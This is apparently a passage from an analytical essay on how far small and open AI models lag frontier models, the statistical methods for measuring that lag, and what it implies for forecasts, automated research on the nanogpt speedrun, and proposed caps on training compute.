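Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI decides that an open model has caught up. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Epoch recalculated the index many times, each time from a different random sample of the scores. An open model counts as having caught up with an earlier closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, even if its best estimate is lower. Requiring a higher best estimate raises the measured lag from four months to six.

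Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. The frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so under the strict rule Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. But the two scores are less than 2 points apart, and each has an uncertainty range more than 10 points wide. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, its lag is a little over four months, counted from 11 December, when GPT-5.2 raised the frontier again.

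The remaining difference between six months and seven is well within the uncertainty, since the 90 per cent interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or about six to nine months at 14 points a year.

The 5 per cent rule is reasonable if you want to know whether an open model might have caught up, but it makes the lag look shorter when scores are noisier. This could distort a comparison of small models with large ones, since small models often have fewer test results. In Epoch AI's data, the 90 per cent interval for gpt-oss-20b is 12 points wide, equal to about ten months of frontier progress, while the interval for GPT-5 mini is less than 4 points wide.

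The gap between open and closed models doesn't measure the lag of small models, because open models aren't necessarily small. It combines the effects of size, money, secrecy and talent, and it varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks and about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture. The closest equivalent for small models is still the comparison between the frontier and models that fit on a gaming GPU, which were 6 to 12 months behind.

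### Correlation at different delays

Another approach is to compare small models' scores with the frontier's scores from the same date, then from three months earlier, then six, and so on. The delay with the highest correlation is supposed to be the lag.

Correlating the two groups' scores at different delays fails to show which group leads when both improve steadily. Suppose the frontier score is 130 + 14t, where t is the time in years, and small models follow the same line nine months later, so their score is 119.5 + 14t. Small models are always 10.5 points below the frontier's current score, level with its score nine months ago, and 21 points below its score nine months from now. Correlation ignores constant differences like these and measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it is exactly 1 at every delay, including delays at which small models would be in the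 lead.

Real scores don't rise in perfectly straight lines, but they come close enough for the problem to remain. Small models' scores would also correlate very strongly with unrelated things that rose over the same period, such as the height of a child born in 2023.

The horizontal distance between the two lines is nine months. But this distance can't show whether a change in one group comes before a change in the other, because neither line ever changes direction. Only departures from the trend, such as a sudden jump or a slow year, can show that.

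To test for a lead or lag, researchers use differencing, which replaces each score with its change since the previous period. If frontier and small models both gain a constant amount each month, about 1.2 points, differencing leaves two flat lines and no correlation to calculate. If the frontier also gains 6 points in month 10 and small models gain 6 points in month 19, the monthly changes match perfectly at a delay of nine months and hardly at all at any other. If small models had jumped in month 1 instead, the match would appear with small models leading by nine months.

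However, differencing removes most of the signal and keeps all the noise. If two scores each have an independent error of 2 points, the change between them has an error of about 2.8 points, more than twice the frontier's monthly gain.

### Granger causality and cointegration

Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, is a more formal version of this idea. You first predict small models' progress from their own past progress. Then you add the frontier's past progress and check whether the predictions improve by more than chance would explain. In its simplest form the equation is

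Δs(t) = c + a·Δs(t−1) + b·Δf(t−1) + error

where Δs is the change in small models' score, Δf is the change in the frontier's score, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. If b is clearly different from zero, frontier progress helps to predict small-model progress. You then swap the two groups and repeat the test. Small models lead, in this sense, if their past helps to predict the frontier and the frontier's past doesn't help to predict them.

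Granger causality doesn't prove that one development caused another. A company might invent a training method and use it in a small model that takes two months to train and a large one that takes eight. The small model's improvement would predict the large model's, but cancelling the small model wouldn't have delayed the large one. A reliable predictor is useful to a forecaster whatever the cause, but someone deciding whether to fund research on small models needs to know whether that work would lead to advances in large ones.

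Two scores are cointegrated if each can drift a long way but the gap between them keeps returning to its usual size. If the scores of small and frontier models are cointegrated, the way the gap returns to normal can show which group adjusts to the other. Suppose the gap is usually 10 points and a frontier breakthrough widens it to 16. If small models then close 30 per cent of the excess each quarter, they gain an additional 1.8 points in the next quarter and 1.3 in the one after, until the gap is back to 10. That would be good evidence that small models follow. If small models had improved first and the frontier had then restored the usual gap, that would be evidence that small models lead.

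### Why a few years of releases show so little

These methods work best with long, regular data series, such as decades of monthly prices, but the series for AI is short and irregular. Epoch AI's data contain only 18 models that set a new ECI record between March 2023 and June 2026, and none of them came out in the eleven months after GPT-4.

A Granger test that allows for delays of up to a year would be meaningless on quarterly data from March 2023 to September 2026. Those three and a half years contain 14 quarters, which give 13 quarterly changes. The equation needs four past changes from each group and a constant, so there are nine numbers to estimate. The first four changes don't have a full year of changes before them, so only nine are left to fit. Nine adjustable numbers can fit nine data points perfectly whether or not the groups are connected.

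Using daily scores doesn't help much. Carrying each record forward until the next one turns the 13 records from September 2024 to June 2026 into more than 600 daily values, but these still contain only 13 releases' worth of information. A test that treated them as 600 independent observations would greatly understate the uncertainty.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes closest to measuring how well such tests work. It tested a detection method on artificial benchmark scores in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. The method fitted two joined lines to the estimated capability of the best models, placed the join where it best fit the data, and reported an acceleration if the later line was steep enough compared with the earlier one. With moderate noise, it detected the change within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the usual level made detection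 take about four times as long.

The method's weakness was that, when the artificial data contained no acceleration, it still detected one 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the record. A test of lead or lag needs a detection in each of the two groups. If neither group had accelerated and false alarms in the two were independent, both would still show a false alarm about 14 per cent of the time, and you would find a lead or lag that did not exist.

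The method can also miss real changes. On the actual record, it found that frontier progress had sped up 1.95-fold in April 2024. This was the clearest acceleration in the history of these models, but it fell just under the researchers' twofold threshold, so the method wouldn't have flagged it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and notes that real accelerations may be more gradual than the sudden one in the simulation.

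### Reasoning models as a natural event

An event study avoids some of these problems by starting from a known event instead of searching for one. You pick the date of an important change and check when each group's progress departed from its earlier trend. The best candidate is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

The frontier clearly jumped at around that time and then began to rise faster. Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record and another to the 10 non-reasoning models that were the best of their kind. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. On the day of the release, the reasoning line is already nearly 5 points higher, or about nine months of progress at the old pace.

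Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight patterns, including a single straight line, several smooth curves, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The researchers fitted each pattern to the early data, predicted the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. Separate lines predicted best on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths tests. A single line did best on the fourth, WeirdML, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of maths and programming, which companies have deliberately targeted, so progress on other tasks may not have changed as much.

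Some of the smooth curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines. If progress sped up smoothly, neither group has a turning point that can be dated.

Researchers who agree that there was a break still disagree about when it happened. Epoch AI earlier dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024 and the acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. April is five months before the first reasoning model came out. One likely reason for the early date is that the method requires the slow and fast trend lines to meet. If you extend the reasoning line backwards from September 2024, it crosses the non-reasoning line in early February, so a sudden jump in September can look like a bend several months earlier. That error is about as large as the lag an event study is meant to measure.

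### Looking for the same break in small models

The same table of ECI scores includes many small models. These are the open models with up to 40 billion parameters that scored higher than every earlier one:

| Model | Parameters | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B | 33 billion | February 2023 | 106.9 |
| InternLM-20B | 20 billion | September 2023 | 111.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 14 billion | September 2023 | 112.6 |
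| Yi-34B | 34 billion | November 2023 | 117.0 |
| Phi-3-small | 7.4 billion | April 2024 | 121.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | June 2024 | 122.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | December 2024 | 131.0 |
| Magistral Small 1.0 | 24 billion | June 2025 | 134.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 20 billion | August 2025 | 136.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35 billion | February 2026 | 144.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 35 billion | April 2026 | 145.0 |

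A straight line through the scores of the six small models from before September 2024 rises by about 12 points a year, and a line through the five later ones rises by about 11. The small models show no sign of the acceleration seen at the frontier, either before or after that date. This is a rough calculation from eleven uncertain scores, not an Epoch AI finding, but it shows how hard the test is. Small models were already improving twice as fast as the frontier, perhaps because their developers had started so far behind. That rapid improvement could easily hide the effect of a new method.

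Whether small models fell further behind depends on whether the gap is measured in points or months. At release, Gemma 2 27B was about 8 points below the frontier, and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B was nearly 14 points below. But Gemma 2 27B was at least 15 months behind, because it still hadn't matched the original GPT-4, released 15 months earlier. Qwen 3.6 was only 12 months behind. The gap grew in points but shrank in months because the frontier was now gaining more than twice as many points per month.

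The table also omits some of the most relevant models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which scored far higher on GPQA Diamond than the ordinary version. It came out in January 2025, so small open models had improved greatly through reasoning training within about four months of o1-preview. That supports the view that frontier models lead.

OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview, so the lag within OpenAI was zero by release date. o1-mini scored slightly higher on the ECI, 136.6 against 135.8, although the uncertainty in each score is larger than the difference. The four-month lag may therefore be the time other companies needed to copy OpenAI, rather than the time a method takes to pass from large models to small ones.

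The choice of event can also bias the test. Reasoning models are an obvious choice because they changed the frontier so visibly. Nobody would have chosen an improvement that appeared first in small models and reached the frontier gradually or not at all. A fair study would use the same rule to find breaks in both groups before deciding which ones to compare.

### What experiments can settle

More years of data would reduce noise, but they would not separate the effects of compute, methods, training text and teacher models, which all change at once. Comparing models within one family, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did with Llama, only partly solves this problem.

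In controlled experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues, the researcher decides what changes. If two models differ only in their method, any consistent difference in their results must come from the method. Data on released models can't isolate a method's effect in this way, however much is collected, because companies don't choose their methods at random.

An experiment can show whether small models could have benefited from a method before frontier models did. They could have if the method helps a 100-million-parameter model as much as a 100-billion-parameter one, but not if it helps only the larger one. Experiments don't show which models actually benefited first, so a test of lead or lag also needs release dates. For example, a company might discover a method that works at every size, use it in its flagship model and keep it secret for a year. The frontier would then lead, even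 though the method could have been used in small models first.

### A test that could tell the three views apart

A good test could define the small group as models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever the year, and the frontier group as models within a factor of three of the largest training run at the time. These definitions allow either group to come first. Researchers should also split the small group into models trained on a larger model's outputs and models trained without them, since the second view depends on distillation. The main obstacle is that companies rarely publish training compute. Epoch AI's table has no estimate for most of the closed models released in 2026, so companies would have to give researchers the figures in confidence.

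Researchers should test every model in the same way, using private benchmarks to limit the effect of tuning. They should then use the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to subtract the improvement due to compute, and track the remaining improvement in each group every quarter.

They would look for changes of pace in both groups by the same rule. They would also forecast each group's next six months twice, once from its own history and once with the other group's history added, and see whether the extra history reduced the error. This is a Granger test on data that the equation hasn't seen, which makes it harder to pass by luck. Finally, they would run controlled experiments on the main methods behind each change of pace. The three views predict different results:

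| Test | Small models lead | Frontier models lead | The order depends on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of pace | Usually appear first in small models | Usually appear first at the frontier | Appear in either order, depending on the method |
| Forecasts | Small models' history improves frontier forecasts | Frontier history improves small-model forecasts | Neither helps consistently |
| Small models trained without a teacher | Improve as early as distilled ones | Improve later or more slowly than distilled ones | Improve early only from methods that work at small scale |
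| Controlled experiments | Most gains found in small models hold in large ones | Much of small models' gain disappears without a better teacher | Gains grow or shrink with compute, and this predicts which group benefits first |

Before using real scores, researchers should test the whole procedure on artificial data in which they know which group leads. If it can't find a six-month lead that they put there, a failure to find one in the real data is only weak evidence that there is none. They should also publish their groups, rules and predictions in advance, because they have enough choices to produce almost any lag.

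The hardest part is getting enough cases. If small and frontier models were equally likely to change pace first, the same group would lead in all of six changes about 3 per cent of the time, so six out of six would be fairly convincing. But the ECI record has only one clear change of pace in about three and a half years, and at that rate six would take about two decades. Dating the first use of individual techniques in each group would provide many more cases, perhaps enough within a year or two. This would show which group gets new methods first, but not whether a change of pace in one group predicts a change in the other.

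## What a lead or a lag would mean for forecasts

Forecasters can't wait two decades for better evidence, so they have to decide now how much a fast year in small models should change their expectations of the frontier. This decision matters a lot because yearly rates compound. The table applies three rates to a fixed budget of 10²⁴ FLOP: the speedrun's, the usual estimate for pre-training, and Ho's best guess including later training. The last column gives the compute a developer would have needed to get the same results with the methods of three years earlier.

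| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after two years | Gain after three years | What 10²⁴ FLOP is then worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.1-fold | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 10²⁷ |

For comparison, the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or 69-fold in three years. On a logarithmic scale, freezing compute for three years would remove about 75 per cent of expected progress at the lowest rate of efficiency gains and 38 per cent at the highest. This holds only if the freeze wouldn't slow the search for better methods, which is disputed.

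### Reading small models under each view

If small models lead, faster progress in cheap public experiments is an early sign of faster progress at the frontier. Muon took seven to nine months to get from the speedrun to Kimi K2, so a burst of speedrun progress in January would suggest faster progress in large models by autumn.

The strength of the warning depends on how much of the gain carries over to the frontier. If the speedrun's rate rose from 1.6-fold to 3-fold a year and the whole gain carried over, methods at the frontier would improve 27-fold in three years. If only half of it did, on a logarithmic scale, they would improve about 1.7-fold a year, or about 5-fold in three years. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A forecaster should therefore give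 more weight to a technique that has already worked at two or three model sizes than to a new record at one.

If frontier models lead, forecasters can use today's best systems as good evidence of what small models will do next year, but a new small model is poor evidence about next year's best systems. Going by Epoch AI's lags, a score that only frontier models can reach today should be possible within 6 to 12 months on a single gaming GPU that costs under $2,500.

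The length of the lag matters most for dangerous abilities. When a frontier model becomes good enough to help a novice develop a biological weapon, the company that runs it can still look for misuse and block the people responsible. Nobody can do that once a model with the same ability runs on a home computer. The lag between the two is the time governments and companies have to prepare.

If the order depends on scale, rates measured in small experiments can be too low or too high. In the earlier invented example, method A's gain grew 1.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. When developers increase their compute 4.1-fold a year, that gain grows about 1.28-fold a year without any new discovery. A yearly test on small models of a fixed size would show no growth. Data filtering could make the measured rate too high, since its large gains in small models shrink with enough training.

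On this view, a forecaster who wants to extrapolate a gain needs measurements at several levels of compute and a separate forecast of how fast compute will grow. If compute stopped growing, method A's yearly 1.28-fold improvement would stop too.

### A forecast that fell due in September 2026

Forecasts with a date and a number are a good way to check this kind of reasoning. MIRI's analysis of catch-up progress included one, and the reader who had objected to the analysis replied with another.

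Both forecasts started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open model released on 29 September 2025. MIRI gave the model's training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as 65.9. The forecasts were for the least training compute that any model scoring 65 would have used by 29 September 2026.

| Forecaster | Best guess (FLOP) | 80 per cent range (FLOP) | Fall in one year |
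|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's author | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold |
| The reader | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | about 13-fold |

The best guesses are close, but the reader's range is narrower than MIRI's. If the figure had fallen threefold, it would have been about 1.3 × 10²⁴, which is inside MIRI's range but outside the reader's.

The forecasts can't be resolved as written, because the index no longer measures the same thing. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0, the top score fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported. In June 2026 it upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In early August the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63. Artificial Analysis then dropped GPQA Diamond as too easy and added harder tests, and by 7 September Claude Opus 5 scored 51 and the two leaders scored 53.

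Three weeks before the forecasts fell due, no model was near 65, whatever it had cost to train. That doesn't mean progress had stopped, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score had also fallen sharply. Copies of the index on other websites listed it at 32.9 in May (Design for Online's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp*) and 25.4 in July (LLMBase).

The old index was a plain average of ten tests, so somebody could rebuild it and run new models on it. But the starting score of 65.9 is doubtful. The ten test scores that LLMBase lists for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp average 57.1. If those are the ten tests in the old index, the 65.9 may belong to another version of the model. In that case, the forecasts were about a higher level of ability than DeepSeek reached with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

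A rough substitute is to use the model's own ECI score as the standard. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* gives that score as 144. Two small open models have since matched it, Qwen 3.5 Flash in February 2026 and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B in April. If the April model took as much compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model of similar size from a year earlier, it used about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of DeepSeek's figure. That is inside both ranges but near the top of the reader's. A model trained with less compute may have reached 144 by the end of September.

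That makes both forecasts look reasonable, though the compute figure is a guess and a small model's ECI can be wrong by several points. The forecasts would have been easier to settle if their terms had included a specific reference model and the same tests for both models on the same date.

### Claude Fable 5 on an ordinary laptop

In mid-2026, Pateder forecast in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* that by early 2029, a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 should run on an ordinary laptop with about 16 GB of memory, the kind that cost $1,000 in 2026. The forecast is about running models rather than training them.

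Pateder reasons from trends in the best models, the best open models, and the best open models small enough to run on a laptop. He assumes that open models are about four months behind the frontier on tests and that laptop models are further behind. He doesn't allow for any improvement in laptops, which makes the forecast cautious. But the forecast covers only test scores, and he expects equal performance on real work to take another 6 to 12 months, until sometime between mid-2029 and early 2030.

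The forecast allows about two and a half years, much longer than the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI measured for gaming GPUs. The laptop's smaller memory explains some of the difference. If the operating system and the text leave 10 GB for parameters, a model can have about 18 billion, compared with the 40 billion that Epoch AI allowed for the RTX 5090. In the earlier hypothetical example, halving a model's size put it another half a year behind the frontier. Adding that to Epoch AI's 6 to 12 months, a laptop would match Fable 5 in a year to a year and a half, well before 2029.

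Other people who follow local models also expect a longer lag than Epoch AI's figure suggests. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a model running on one RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, to match GLM-5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. If GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the closed models, the model on the gaming GPU would be nearly two years behind the frontier.

Models that run on expensive laptops have improved quickly. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best open model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory went from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index between May 2024 and May 2026, with no change in the laptop's memory. However, that laptop has eight times as much memory as the $1,000 machine. The index also changed, which makes the two scores hard to compare.

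The strongest reason for caution is that a model with 18 billion parameters may learn to reason like Fable 5 without having room for all the knowledge stored in Fable 5. In the current version of the index, Artificial Analysis gives 15 per cent of the weight to 3,000 questions scored on whether the model answers correctly and whether it makes things up. A small model could match Fable 5 on the coding tests years before it does so on these questions.

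Pateder's forecast depends on small models continuing to follow the frontier, but it could hold even if the frontier stopped advancing. Fable 5 already exists, so developers can train small models on its outputs for as long as Anthropic sells access. If Anthropic and its competitors restricted access to their best models, models that run on laptops would probably take longer to catch up.

The index will have changed again by 2029, and Anthropic may have withdrawn Fable 5. Someone who wants to settle the forecast should therefore record Fable 5's answers to a private set of questions while the model is still available.

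### Speeding up research without more compute

The order of gains also matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. If AI systems did most AI research, they might find methods that make them more capable or cheaper to run, which would help them find still better methods. People call this a software explosion because it wouldn't require more chips.

Whether the process speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, r. In the model that Epoch AI's newsletter describes, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and each gain in efficiency lets a company run proportionally more AI researchers on the same chips. The second doubling needs twice as much research as the first, and the third needs four times as much.

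| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that these estimates assume efficiency improves threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold, r is about twice as high for the same amount of research, and an explosion looks much more likely.

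But the same estimates attribute all of that progress to research. If much of it came from using Transformers with increasing compute, research achieved less than it seemed to, and r is lower. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would also lose the gains that used to come from growing compute. Ho finds this argument the stronger of the two and now considers an explosion less likely. He still gives roughly a 15 per cent chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year.

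AI systems could get round the limit by writing better training text or building better practice tasks, neither of which obviously requires larger training runs. They could also look for methods that scale unusually well. Josephson takes DeepSeek-V3, which needed about a tenth of Llama 3's compute, as evidence that better methods can make up for a shortage of chips. But he adds that the most valuable methods DeepSeek used work best at scale, and he thinks the speed of any takeoff depends on how easily AI systems can find methods like these.

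Forethought argues that scale dependence can raise or lower a forecast of progress at fixed compute. It lowers the forecast if the future resembles the past. Efficiency that doubles every 13 months, the rate at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, grows 7-fold in three years, compared with 23-fold if it doubles every 8 months.

A lag could also raise the forecast. Each new level of compute may make methods useful that were worthless below it, so past rates would be a worse guide. If companies built up to training runs of 10³² FLOP and AI systems then took over the research, they might find many methods that nobody could have found at 10²⁷, even with no further growth in compute. The evidence for this is much thinner than for a lower forecast, which is at least based on measurements, although they come from very small models. Forethought relies on analogies, such as the human brain, which is largely a scaled-up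 primate brain but can do things that no other primate's can.

### AI agents on the speedrun

The speedrun is an obvious place for automated research because each experiment takes little compute and produces a single number. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two AI agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7. The agents competed in a track where entrants try to reach a target loss in the fewest steps and can change only the optimizer and related settings.

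The agents did about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Claude Code got down to 2,930 steps and Codex to 2,950, against a human record of 2,990, so the best result was a 2 per cent improvement. Even if the full gain carried over to large models, it would be much smaller than the 1.2-fold gains that frontier companies are said to find often.

The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they depended on ideas that human contestants had published. In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and none of the agents' ideas beat the baseline. Claude Code found one of the most useful methods, Contra-Muon, only because the staff restarted it and it then checked the contest's public code.

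They also sometimes dropped a new optimizer that did badly without first adjusting the learning rate, which is an easy mistake to make with scale-dependent methods. They gave up on SOAP this way in the first round, yet SOAP was part of the combination that later set the record.

Compute was not the constraint. Each run used about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the whole project something like 10²² FLOP, less than 1 per cent of what Kimi K2 took to train. A large company could afford thousands of such projects, but more tuning at one model size would be a poor way to advance the frontier, because small adjustments that suit one size are the gains least likely to carry over to larger models. Prime Intellect reports no tests of the winning combination in larger models.

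Prime Intellect calls the results a lower bound on what agents could do, and companies have released stronger models since May 2026. It also asks whether agents could progress to a trillion-parameter model through a series of contests with increasing compute budgets. That would be a much better test, because the agents would have to keep the methods whose gains grow with compute and drop those whose gains fade.

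### Whether a cap on training compute would hold

Some people want governments to limit compute. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would both have exceeded that cap.

The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After three years, the largest legal run would then match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP using today's methods. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, it would match a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Mohri and colleagues' estimate for the largest pre-training runs so far. The treaty would therefore restrict AI research as well, which the proposal concedes is controversial and normally a bad idea.

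If most gains depend on scale, a cap on the size of training runs should work better. It would also limit the gains from known methods and keep developers from reaching the scales at which new methods start to help. Forethought concludes that there would then be less need to restrict research. The *AI 2040* plan would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing the discovery of new methods. Forethought doubts this plan for the same reason, since larger runs make good methods easier to notice.

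One argument against relying on a cap is that small models catch up quickly. In MIRI's comparison of two Qwen models, the newer one outperformed the older one and would have been legal under the proposed limit, which the older one would have broken. Developers under a cap could also keep improving their training text or let models reason for longer when they answer. Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress without stopping it, and thinks that gains at low compute make it hard to decide where to set a legal threshold.

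If frontier models lead, though, this catching up would eventually end if nobody could legally train a better teacher. A cap would then do more to prevent new dangerous abilities than to stop existing ones from spreading. If small models lead, the cap would become less effective every year.

A government could respond by lowering the cap as methods improve. To keep a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP equally strict after three years, it would have to lower it to 2.4 × 10²³ if efficiency improved at the speedrun's rate, 3.7 × 10²² at threefold a year, or 10²¹ at tenfold. At the GPU price used earlier, a run of 10²¹ FLOP costs about $2,400, so inspectors would have to find training runs that a hobbyist could pay for.
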